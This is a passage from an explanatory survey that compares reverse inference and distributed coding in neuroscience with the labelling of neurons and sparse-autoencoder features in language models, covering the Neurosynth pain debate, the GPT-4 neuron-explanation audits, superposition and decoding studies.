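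Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, applied Neurosynth to the dorsal anterior cingulate, a region near the midline of the brain, above the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Researchers disagreed about its function and had linked it to pain, executive control, conflict detection and salience (the quality that makes something stand out). Across 10,903 studies, Lieberman and Eisenberger found that all four tend to activate the region. They then tested which of the four could be inferred from activity there. Of eight locations they checked, seven had a statistically significant link to "pain", one to "conflict", and none to "executive" or "salience". They called the involvement in pain "unequivocal" and argued that reverse inference had a bad reputation only because researchers had attempted it with the wrong data.

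Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, rejected Lieberman and Eisenberger's conclusion in two blog posts. In the second, *Still not selective* (2015), he objected that they had compared Z-scores, which measure how confident one can be that a link exists. A weak link can have a high Z-score if enough studies contribute to it. To infer pain from activity, a researcher needs the probability of pain given the activity, which requires a prior.

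Neurosynth's website gives every word a prior of 50%, which puts the posterior for "pain" between about 70% and 90% in the areas linked to it. But "pain" occurs in only about 3.5% of the studies. With 3.5% as the prior, the posterior is no higher than 10% in most of the dorsal anterior cingulate, and it peaks at 15 to 20% in a different region. A Bayes factor of 3 raises a prior of 50% to 75%, but a prior of 3.5% to only about 10%. "Motor" occurs in 18% of studies, and its posterior is higher than that of "pain" throughout the dorsal anterior cingulate, although its Z-scores there are mostly lower.

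Yarkoni had chosen the 50% prior so that common words would not swamp rare ones. He did not think 3.5% was right either, because it reflects how often researchers write about pain, and no one knows how often people in general are processing it. He concluded that the problem is inherent rather than a fault of Neurosynth. Reverse inference requires a defensible prior, however large the database.

The following year ten researchers, including Wager, Atlas, Poldrack and Yarkoni, replied in a letter titled *Pain in the ACC?*. They distrusted word counts because a paper can mention a topic without studying it. They read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that had reported activity near one of the supposedly pain-selective locations, and found that only 12% were about pain. A 2018 review, *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, gives their figures for other topics as 19% for attention,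 12% each for emotion and memory, and 8% for language. Sorting studies by hand is more trustworthy but doesn't scale, since a single manual review can take hundreds of hours, according to *Neurosynth Compose*, which presents a newer platform for such analyses.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. If about 3.5% of all studies concern pain and 12% of those that activate this spot do, then activity there makes pain roughly three times as likely, though the comparison is rough because one figure comes from word counts and the other from reading. Lieberman and Eisenberger therefore had grounds for linking the region to pain. But a study that activates it is still probably about something else, contrary to what "selective for pain" suggests. In their reply to Yarkoni's first post, they retreated to a weaker definition, which requires only that pain activate the region more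 reliably than the other terms of interest do. Whether a region meets that definition depends on which other terms the researcher has thought of.

### Whether the list of functions is right

Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, defend a modest use of reverse inference. They treat it as abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for reasoning from a fact to a possible explanation. Peirce's example was a person who finds fossil fish far inland and supposes the sea once covered the land. Strong abduction is supposed to justify believing the explanation, while weak abduction only identifies it as a hypothesis worth testing.

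In 2003, Eisenberger and Lieberman saw activity in the cingulate when people felt socially rejected, and inferred that rejection shares mechanisms with physical pain. This was a productive hypothesis but premature as a conclusion, since Wager and colleagues cite later work in which the region represented pain and rejection in separable ways.

Calzavarini and Cevolani also discuss a standard objection to strong abduction, that the best available explanation may be the "best of a bad lot". For reverse inference, the lot is the researcher's list of mental functions. BrainMap divided cognition into attention, language, memory, music, reasoning and a few others, and Poldrack doubted that such coarse categories match the organization of the mind. He thought powerful reverse inference would have to wait for a detailed "cognitive ontology", an agreed catalogue of mental processes like the one geneticists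 have for gene functions. Bayes' theorem cannot correct a bad catalogue. The same calculation over Gall's 27 faculties would return a posterior for each, including parental love, without any sign that the list was wrong.

Some disagreements about whether a region is selective are really about how to catalogue functions. One area at the back of the left temporal lobe responds to the forms of words, the structure of animals and other things. Price and Friston proposed a single, more abstract label for all of these, "sensori-motor integration". Pessoa replies that any region has a single function if the label is abstract enough, and that the most extreme such label, "cognitive function", is useless. He thinks most regions take part in many functions and most functions involve many regions. He would study networks of regions instead, though he expects the networks to overlap in the same way.

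In *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) collected scans of 837 people from 30 studies. They described each of the 196 experimental conditions with terms such as "faces", "digits" and "right hand", and trained a classifier to predict the terms from the scans. The classifier could identify the terms that applied to new tasks in studies that were not used to train it.

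A classifier that learns to tell right-hand movements from everything else will usually accept left-hand movements too, because most of the other examples involve no hands. The researchers therefore also trained classifiers on direct contrasts between neighbouring terms. They could use only terms that occurred in more than one study, which left "language" as the only term for higher cognition. Accurate prediction shows that the terms are useful for describing these experiments, but not that the brain divides its work in the same way. A different set of terms might have predicted equally well.

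### How GPT-4 labelled 307,200 neurons

Neuroscientists had to gather their evidence from thousands of separate experiments. In a language model, one program can collect all the evidence and another can write the labels. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) did this at OpenAI for GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used the much more capable GPT-4 to write the labels, following a three-step method.

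1. Explain: the program finds excerpts on which the neuron is highly active and gives GPT-4 the tokens together with the neuron's activation on each, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarize it. GPT-4 replies with a short phrase, such as "days of the week".
2. Simulate: GPT-4 receives the phrase and some text, without the activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
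3. Score: the program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

In the first step, GPT-4 receives text selected because the neuron was active on it, and generates a label for what the activity might indicate. This is a reverse inference, like the one a neuroscientist makes when interpreting brain activity in a paper's discussion section. The simulation then tests the label largely in the forward direction, from the concept to the activity.

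OpenAI released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons and reported that the vast majority scored poorly. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI interpreted as the label explaining most of the neuron's behaviour when it is most active. GPT-4 also wrote worse labels than people did. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring label only describes a correlation and might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' labels for BERT did. Such a label also does not explain what the neuron is for. A neuron that fires on full stops could help later layers predict a capital letter, or it could help the model count sentences.

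In their survey of labelling methods, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) also warn that the simulator is itself a language model that nobody fully understands, so a high score may come from its skill at guessing patterns rather than from the quality of the label.

### An audit of the best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked whether the highest-scoring of these labels were true. They counted about 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8 and drew 300 of them at random. For each label, they built two sets of sentences. For the first, they used another model, GPT-3.5, to generate 20 words or phrases that fit the label and a sentence containing each. For the second, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to classify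 whether each passage fit the label. They checked the results by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

Huang and colleagues treated each label as a prediction of when the neuron fires. Precision, the share of passages fitting the label on which the neuron fired, averaged 0.64. Recall, the share of the neuron's firings that came from passages fitting the label, averaged 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. When they paired labels with random neurons instead, the F1 score was zero, so the labels do carry information.

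The recall of 0.50 measures the reverse inference. Concluding from a neuron's firing on the test sentences that its labelled concept was present would have been wrong about half the time, even though these were the labels to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday evening, but it did not fire on a mention of Thursday, and it did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled "color-related words", fired on violet and pink but not on magenta, and also fired in a sentence about someone opening a bakery.

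The test was strict in counting any activation above zero as firing, because OpenAI had claimed only to describe the strongest activity. A higher threshold might well have raised the recall, but it would also have discarded the weaker activations, which can make up most of what a neuron contributes to the model.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the neurons as their labels suggest. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, then copying in its activation from the same sentence about 2000 should change the answer to 2001. They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, on single neurons and on groups. No single neuron changed the answer as its label predicted in any of the tasks. Groups chosen by label mostly did no better than groups chosen at random, with a partial exception for numbers. The effects were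 much larger when they ignored the labels and chose neurons whose activations tracked the concept in the test sentences.

The failure of single neurons is weaker evidence than the failure of the groups, because if many neurons carry the same information, changing one will have little effect even when its label is correct. But the groups chosen by activation show that the test could detect neurons that matter, and GPT-4's labels did not identify those neurons.

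### Why a high score can hide these errors

A label can score above 0.8 and still be wrong half the time because of the text used for scoring. The score comes from ten excerpts, five in which the neuron was at its most active and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", as the label predicts. The mistake can appear only if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of that is

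1 − (1 − 0.001)^5 ≈ 0.5%

In the other 99.5% of cases the label can get a perfect score, although it is wrong about one of its two years.

For the same reason, the score can miss the opposite error, in which a label leaves out something the neuron responds to. Suppose the neuron also fires moderately on an unrelated phrase that occurs in one excerpt in 1,000. That phrase is not in the neuron's five strongest excerpts and probably won't be in the random five either. A neuron could have hundreds of such phrases, which together might account for half of its firings. It is therefore not surprising that, among the 300 labels, those with higher scores from GPT-4 did not tend to have a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

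A recall measured on test sentences also need not hold in ordinary text, where most concepts are rare. Consider an invented example. A concept is present in 1 of every 1,000 tokens, and a neuron fires on 64% of those tokens and on only 0.5% of all the others. The Bayes factor is 0.64 / 0.005, or 128, which counts as very strong evidence. In a million tokens, however, the numbers come out like this:

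| | Tokens | Neuron fires |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 1,000 | 640 |
| Concept absent | 999,000 | 4,995 |

Of the 5,635 firings, 640, or about 11%, come from the concept. If the concept were present in 1 of every 20 tokens, as it might be in a specialized collection, 87% of the same neuron's firings would come from the concept. If deception is rare, a developer who uses a highly selective neuron as an alarm for it could still find that most of the warnings are false.

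### Labels since 2025

Newer methods try to fix particular weaknesses of the 2023 procedure, such as its rule of one label per neuron. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several AI agents. The first lists everything the neuron's top excerpts might have in common. Others break that list into single conditions and group the ones with similar meanings. The last agent rewrites the label for each group over about five rounds, checking each version against the neuron's real activations.

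In the layers they tested, Liu and colleagues found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, and between two and three in smaller models from Google and Alibaba. The rewriting raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. Several labels describe a neuron with multiple meanings better than one vague label does, but they make reverse inference harder. If a neuron fires equally often for five unrelated things, each label is right for only one firing in five. Liu and colleagues also begin with the text that activates the neuron most, so they can still miss weaker activity.

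According to Feldhus and Kopf, many researchers have moved from labelling neurons to labelling the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. They hope that each feature has one meaning. The labelling procedure and its risks are much the same. Heap and colleagues (2025) could interpret such features even in transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing.

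The tests of automatic labels have changed more than the labels themselves. Feldhus and Kopf describe a shift away from relying on the simulator's correlation alone. Some newer tests follow Huang and colleagues in comparing a neuron's activity on text that fits the label with its activity on text that does not. Others measure effects on the output. For example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) activate a feature artificially and check whether the model's next words change as expected from the label. This addresses OpenAI's problem with the full stops, since a neuron that signals an upcoming capital letter should affect the output differently from one that counts sentences. Feldhus and Kopf still found that most automatic tests measure only correlation, and they found no standard set of components with agreed labels for comparing methods.

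### Measured base rates and a borrowed vocabulary

In a language model, researchers can measure the base rate that Yarkoni could not supply. They can take a million tokens, mark where the concept occurs, record where the neuron fires and count how often the two coincide. The share of firings that coincide with the concept is the posterior, so they don't need to assume a prior of 50% or 3.5%. The result holds only for that text, because the concept's base rate can differ between, say, programming and legal work. Neuroscientists cannot sample a volunteer's mental life across situations this thoroughly, but researchers studying a model can repeat the count for each kind of use, including the conversations that a company's own customers have with it.

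Someone must still decide where the concept occurs. A short program can find every four-digit year, but many labels are much less precise. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the words "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Each reading gives a different count of the concept's occurrences, and so a different posterior for the same neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal notation such as a programming language might work better than English, although only trained people could read the labels.

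GPT-4 can choose any English phrase as a label, rather than one from a fixed list like BrainMap's. But OpenAI acknowledged that a neuron may represent something people have no word for, and Feldhus and Kopf ask whether labelling models are biased towards simple concepts, such as the names of cities, over relations such as the agreement between a subject and its verb. A neuron that responds to something without a name will still receive a label, because the program prompts GPT-4 for one. The researcher can then measure exactly how often that label's concept is present when the neuron fires, but still not know what the neuron responds to.

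## Distributed coding: when one concept is spread over many neurons

A neuron that fits no label may be one of many that represent a concept jointly. With one neuron per concept, 100 neurons can represent 100 concepts. If each concept instead has its own pattern of 5 active neurons, the number of available patterns is

C(100, 5) = 75,287,520

A code with this capacity is harder to read. Each neuron belongs to 3,764,376 of the patterns, so its activity alone reveals little about which concept is present. A later neuron needs only one connection to detect a concept that has its own neuron, but to detect a pattern it needs five connections and a threshold that only all five inputs together can reach.

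Patterns also interfere with one another. If two concepts that share no neurons are present at once, ten neurons are active, and those ten can be divided into two patterns of five in 126 ways. If every pattern stood for a concept, the activity would not show which of the 126 pairs was present. A workable code therefore uses only a small share of the possible patterns, or relies on few concepts being present at once.

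### Reaching for a button

The motor cortex of monkeys provided a classic example of a distributed code. In *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, Georgopoulos (1986) and two co-workers, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner, trained monkeys to reach from a central button to whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. They studied 282 cells that were active during arm movements. For 224 of them, the firing rate fitted a simple formula:

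rate = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, b is the cell's firing rate for movements at right angles to that direction, and k is the strength of the cell's preference. One cell had b = 17.37 and k = 17.25 impulses per second. By the formula, it fires about 35 times a second when the arm moves in the preferred direction and hardly at all when the arm moves the opposite way. It fires about 26 times a second for any movement at 60 degrees to the preferred direction, so that rate fits a whole cone of movements. The researchers found no cells that responded to just one or two neighbouring targets.

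They combined the cells' firing rates by drawing an arrow for each cell along its preferred direction. The arrow's length was the difference between the cell's rate and b, and it pointed backwards if the rate was below b. The sum of the 224 arrows, which they called the population vector, pointed very nearly in the direction of the movement. In related experiments with two-dimensional movements, they recalculated the vector every 20 milliseconds and found that it predicted the direction before the arm moved. Together, the cells' firing rates specify a direction that no single cell's rate can, though the brain need not compute this sum itself.

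### Linear and nonlinear mixed selectivity

The motor cells together represent one quantity. Many cells in the prefrontal cortex respond to several quantities at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite a 2013 experiment by Rigotti and colleagues as a warning against assuming that the single neuron is the right thing to study.

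Two monkeys saw two objects in succession and had to remember the objects and their order. In the recognition task they released a bar when the same sequence appeared again, and in the recall task they looked at the two objects in the right order. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks made 24 combinations. Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 prefrontal cells. One of them responded to a particular object when it came first, and more strongly in the recognition task.

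They then added noise to each cell's responses so that its average response was the same in both tasks. This removed the cell's selectivity for the task but preserved the differences between individual combinations. The selective neurons stayed in the analysis, although Hu and colleagues write that they were excluded. A decoder using the whole population could still tell the two tasks apart. Its accuracy started at chance and rose during the trial, as the monkeys had more to remember.

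Two made-up cells show how this is possible. Cell 1 fires for object A during recall and for object B during recognition, so its average response is the same in both tasks. Cell 2 fires for object A in either task. Neither is selective for the task, but together they identify it: if both cells fire, or neither does, the task is recall.

A cell has linear mixed selectivity if its firing rate is the sum of one part that depends on the object and another that depends on the task. Cell 1 has nonlinear mixed selectivity because the effect of the object on its firing rate depends on the task. The difference matters for a simple readout, which is a later neuron that adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold.

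Suppose one cell has the value a = 1 when the object is A, another has b = 1 when the task is recall, and both are otherwise 0. The later neuron should fire when exactly one of the two is 1. It must stay silent when both are 0, so its threshold cannot be negative. Each weight alone must exceed the threshold. But then the two weights together exceed it as well, and the neuron wrongly fires when both cells are active. Adding a linear mixed cell with the rate a + b does not help, because a weight on that cell has the same effect as equal weights on the other two. Adding a nonlinear cell c, which fires only when a and b are both 1, solves the problem:

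| a | b | c | a + b − 2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the later neuron now fires in the two middle cases only.

Rigotti and colleagues estimated the size of this advantage. There are 2^24, or about 16.8 million, ways to sort the 24 combinations into two groups, and a simple readout can perform more of these sortings if the population's activity varies along more independent dimensions. The prefrontal activity reached the maximum of 24 dimensions, but only after the researchers added artificial cells modelled on the recorded ones. Simulated cells that each responded to one variable reached fewer than eight. The number of dimensions fell when the monkeys made mistakes on recall trials. This links the mixing to behaviour, but does not show that losing dimensions caused the mistakes.

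It is less clear how common nonlinear mixing is. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that such mixing makes a code more reliable whatever the task, and predicts that the brain uses it widely. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only a limited amount in both areas it compared, with more in the prefrontal one.

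### Superposition: three features in two neurons

Language model researchers usually explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied in small artificial networks in 2022. Suppose a network has to represent three features, French, cooking and computer code, but has only two neurons. It can give each feature a direction, which here is just a pair of activations, and set the three directions 120 degrees apart:

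| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, the network multiplies the current activations by the numbers in that feature's row and adds the results. On a French text the activations are (1, 0), so the readout is 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two features. A rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes this interference and leaves 1, 0 and 0. The other two features work the same way.

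In a French recipe, the French and cooking features are both present, and their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87). The readout is 0.5 for French, 0.5 for cooking and −1 for code, and the rectifier turns the −1 into zero. The network detects the right features, but at half strength. If all three features are present, their directions cancel to (0, 0) and the network detects nothing.

Superposition therefore works best when features are rare. If each of the three features is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, only about 1% of the texts that contain any of them contain more than one. If each is present in half of all texts, the figure is 57%.

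The same table shows why single neurons look polysemantic. Neuron 2 is strongly positive on cooking and strongly negative on code, while neuron 1 has the same activation, −0.5, on both. A researcher who records a single neuron sees only one column of the table, which contains one value from each feature's row.

### Where superposition and mixed selectivity differ

He et al. list mixed selectivity and polysemanticity as one topic common to neuroscience and interpretability. In both, one unit responds to several things. But superposition occurs when a network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. In the example, three features have to fit into two dimensions. The prefrontal activity, by contrast, spread the three variables of the monkeys' task over as many as 24 dimensions.

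In the example, the activations are also plain sums of the features' directions, so the mixing is linear. This saves neurons but does not help a simple readout distinguish new combinations, and the rectifier has to remove the overlap between features. With a third neuron, the network could give each feature its own neuron without losing anything. A nonlinear cell such as c would still be useful however many neurons there were.

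A researcher who wants to separate a polysemantic neuron's responses into distinct features needs to know which explanation applies. If it is superposition, separating French from code recovers what the network represents. If the neuron responds to a combination, separating object A from the recall task discards information that later neurons use. The researcher could count the combination as a feature, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly, and it is hard to decide which ones to include.

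### Why neurons have a special status

All three directions in the table could turn by 60 degrees without changing what the network can do. Neuron 1 would then have activations of 0.5, −1 and 0.5 for French, cooking and code. The readouts, which would use the turned rows, would be the same as before. But neuron 1 would now be positive for both French and code, so it would get a different label.

The layers of a transformer read from the residual stream and write to it with weighted sums, so an engineer could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match and get the same output (apart from details of the rescaling step). The architecture therefore gives no particular reason to expect the individual numbers in the stream to be meaningful on their own.

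Neurons in a feed-forward layer are different because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately, so rotating them changes what the layer computes. Suppose two neurons have totals of (1, −1). A rectifier turns these into (1, 0). If the totals are first rotated by 90 degrees, to (1, 1), the rectifier leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard term "privileged basis" for a set of directions that the architecture singles out in this way. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons during training, but doesn't guarantee it.

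### Sparse autoencoders and their many solutions

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without assuming that they line up with neurons. It takes a list of activations x from some point in the model and calculates

f = σ(W x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

The first line gives f, the strength of each feature. The function σ sets most of these strengths to zero, for example by keeping only the 64 largest. The second line rebuilds the activations by multiplying each feature's direction, a column of D, by its strength and adding up the results. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the reconstruction x̂ close to x. In many versions, it also minimizes a penalty that grows with the number or strength of the active features. In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder with three features would ideally recover the three rows of the table.

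Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether these features are the true units of a model, which would have to be unique, complete and indivisible. They compared autoencoders of different sizes, including eight for one layer of GPT-2 Small that had between 768 and 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction changed. Some features made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already captured, while others improved it by adding information it had missed.

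Larger autoencoders also combined features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can learn six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The sparsity requirement favours the nine combined features, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The feature can therefore be divided, but the split may reflect the second autoencoder's own sparsity requirement rather than how the model works. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether true units exist, and suggested choosing an autoencoder size to suit the task.

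Even at a fixed size, the features depend on chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. They counted two features as the same if the angle between their directions was at most about 46 degrees (a cosine of at least 0.7). By this generous standard, about 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer.

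The unstable features were mostly rare and tied to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions. Training on more text reduced their share, but about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens. A different kind of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but its reconstruction was less accurate. Stability is still a useful check, because it collapsed in a GPT-2 with random weights, even though the features of such a model can receive plausible labels.

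The unstable features changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same subspace, or set of directions, just as two maps of the same town can have grids at different angles. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known features. Eighty could point in any direction, and autoencoders found them almost every time. The other 20 lay in one plane, and the features that autoencoders found there reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

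So a subspace can be more reproducible than the features inside it, but this finding concerns the unstable tenth, not the stable majority. The subspace in GPT-2 was also large, with an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so we learn little about what a feature represents from knowing that it lies there.

### The recent case for neurons

If learned features are not unique, neurons may be worth re-examining. Arora and colleagues tested them on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which had to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice. Then they kept the highest-scoring neurons, fixed all the others at their average activation, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. With a good method for estimating the contributions, about 200 neurons were enough to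 preserve nearly all of that preference. It took about as many autoencoder features to do as well.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse, partly because they used the feed-forward layer's output, in which the neurons' output weights have already mixed the activations. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many output values as activations. They suggest that this is because the nonlinearity acts on the activations, giving them a privileged basis, and not on the mixed output.

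A few neurons can be enough for a task without each one having a clear meaning. In a second test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues traced the answer to 257 neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful labels, which they could sort into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The other 234 also contributed, and the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

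A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, predicts a whole feed-forward layer's output from its input through a few active features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders for models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. They found that many features were effectively single neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. These features typically made up about half of all feature activity in the later layers but were much rarer in the early layers.

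The features that matched a neuron were also the reproducible ones. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with about 256,000 features from different random starting weights, some 20,400 features appeared in both, and 12,600 of those matched a neuron. With a million features, only 22,000 appeared in both. The layer had 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. Most of the features that did not match a neuron were less stable, and in one type of transcoder many had barely moved from their random starting weights.

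This is consistent with the results of Gerasimov and colleagues, whose stable features came from the residual stream, where there are no neurons to match. The starting point matters here too. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the features at the neurons' own directions, the share that ended up roughly aligned with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same accuracy sooner. Two very different lists of features can therefore imitate the same layer equally well.

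Neurons also have clear weaknesses. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but became harder to interpret over the full range. Neurons almost never picked out a specific two-word phrase, whereas the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase for about 76% of the 1,500 phrases tested. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer were active, and none was dedicated to red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented the colour more cleanly. In such cases, one concept does seem to be spread over several neurons.

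### Splitting a neuron into subunits

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, still analyse individual neurons but divide each one into subunits. Their method collects the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to the activation. It then groups the inputs by these contributions, assuming that different concepts activate the neuron through different units in the previous layer, and assigns a subunit to each group.

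Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2, 3 and 1. Pictures of dogs reach it mainly through the first input, pictures of violins through the second, and both use the third. DUNE would create a dog subunit with weights of 2, 0 and 0.5 and a violin subunit with weights of 0, 3 and 0.5. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so the subunits together always give the neuron's exact total, and the network behaves as before. Autoencoders and transcoders only approximate the activations they replace.

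Any other division of the weights would be just as exact, so exactness does not show that the subunits are meaningful. Bağcı and colleagues therefore compared DUNE with random splits, which did much worse. They also measured how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation on new images. In DINOv2, an image model, the average correlation rose from 0.10 for the original units to 0.34 for the subunits, slightly above the best autoencoder's 0.33. A correlation of 0.34 still leaves most of the variation unexplained, and results from an image model may not hold for language.

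DUNE separates several concepts in one neuron, but it treats each neuron independently and does not identify concepts that several neurons share. Bağcı and colleagues note that subunits of different neurons may represent the same concept. In the example of "red", splitting the three neurons might produce three subunits for red, and a researcher would still have to discover that they belong together.

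### Comparing units on the same activations

As in the brain, a selective neuron in a language model may be only part of what represents a concept, and unselective neurons may also contribute. Hu and colleagues propose treating the choice of unit, whether a single neuron or a population, as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the wider population also represents the concept, and one who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons are enough to represent it.

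Researchers can compare neurons, learned features and subspaces on exactly the same activations in a language model, but this kind of comparison is hard in a brain. Rigotti and colleagues had to combine cells recorded at different times as if they had been active together, and they added artificial cells to estimate what a larger population would do. Arora and colleagues tested neurons and autoencoder features in the same way on the same sentences, so their result could not be explained by the differences in animal, session or electrode placement that can affect brain recordings.

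Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced a feed-forward layer first with its most active neurons and then with a transcoder. After they trained a simple correction to the neurons' combined output, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better, while the transcoder reproduced the layer's output more accurately. In this comparison, the better choice depends on whether a researcher wants to explain what the model will predict next or account for everything the layer writes to the residual stream.

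## Decoding information and the problem of false positives

If many neurons carry a concept jointly, a researcher can look for it by decoding all of their activity at once with a classifier. When the classifier succeeds, the activity usually contains information about the concept, but the system may not use that information.

### Reading categories from the visual cortex

In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) tested the traditional view that the brain represents each category of object only in the area that responds to it most strongly. They scanned people looking at faces, cats, houses, bottles, scissors, shoes, chairs and scrambled pictures.

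The public data from the experiment cover six people, each of whom saw every category for 24 seconds in each of 12 runs. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* describes a later reanalysis in which a program trained a classifier on 11 runs and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until each run had been held out once. The held-out run matters because a classifier given many voxels can fit the noise in its training data perfectly. Guessing among the eight categories would be right one time in eight.

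A made-up area with two voxels shows what a classifier can find that an average hides:

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Shoes | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Chairs | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The area responds most to houses and, on average, equally to shoes and chairs. But if a new scan gives 1.3 and 1.1, the pattern is closer to the one for shoes.

Haxby and colleagues could identify the category a person was viewing even after they excluded the areas that responded most to it. Areas that responded most to one category also responded in distinct patterns to each of the others. The researchers concluded that the representations of faces and objects are widely distributed and overlap.

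But the patterns do not settle how the cortex is organized. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained an artificial network on six categories of photographs from an earlier brain study and decoded the activity of one layer. The results agreed both with those of Haxby and colleagues and with those of a 2002 study that contradicted them. If one network can produce both sets of results, neither set is enough to choose between theories of the cortex.

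### Information that the brain may not use

Many neuroscientists take successful decoding as strong evidence of what a pattern of activity represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this assumption the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false, though they think an improved version could justify some of the same inferences.

A classifier can use any consistent difference in activity, whether or not other parts of the brain respond to that difference. If the photographs of shoes were slightly darker than those of chairs, a classifier could tell the two apart by brightness alone, even using activity from an area that plays no part in recognizing shoes.

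One way to test whether the brain uses decoded information is to check whether that information predicts what the person does. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Grootswagers and colleagues, who decoded the category of a picture from activity patterns in much of the visual system but found that only some of those patterns predicted how people categorized the picture.

### One decision across a mouse's brain

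Information that a researcher decodes from one area may also be present in many areas that nobody recorded. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, looked for such information in almost every part of the brain. Twelve laboratories in their collaboration, the International Brain Laboratory, trained 139 mice on the same task. On each trial, the mouse saw a picture on one side of a screen and had to steer it to the middle by turning a wheel with its front paws. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a two-second wait.

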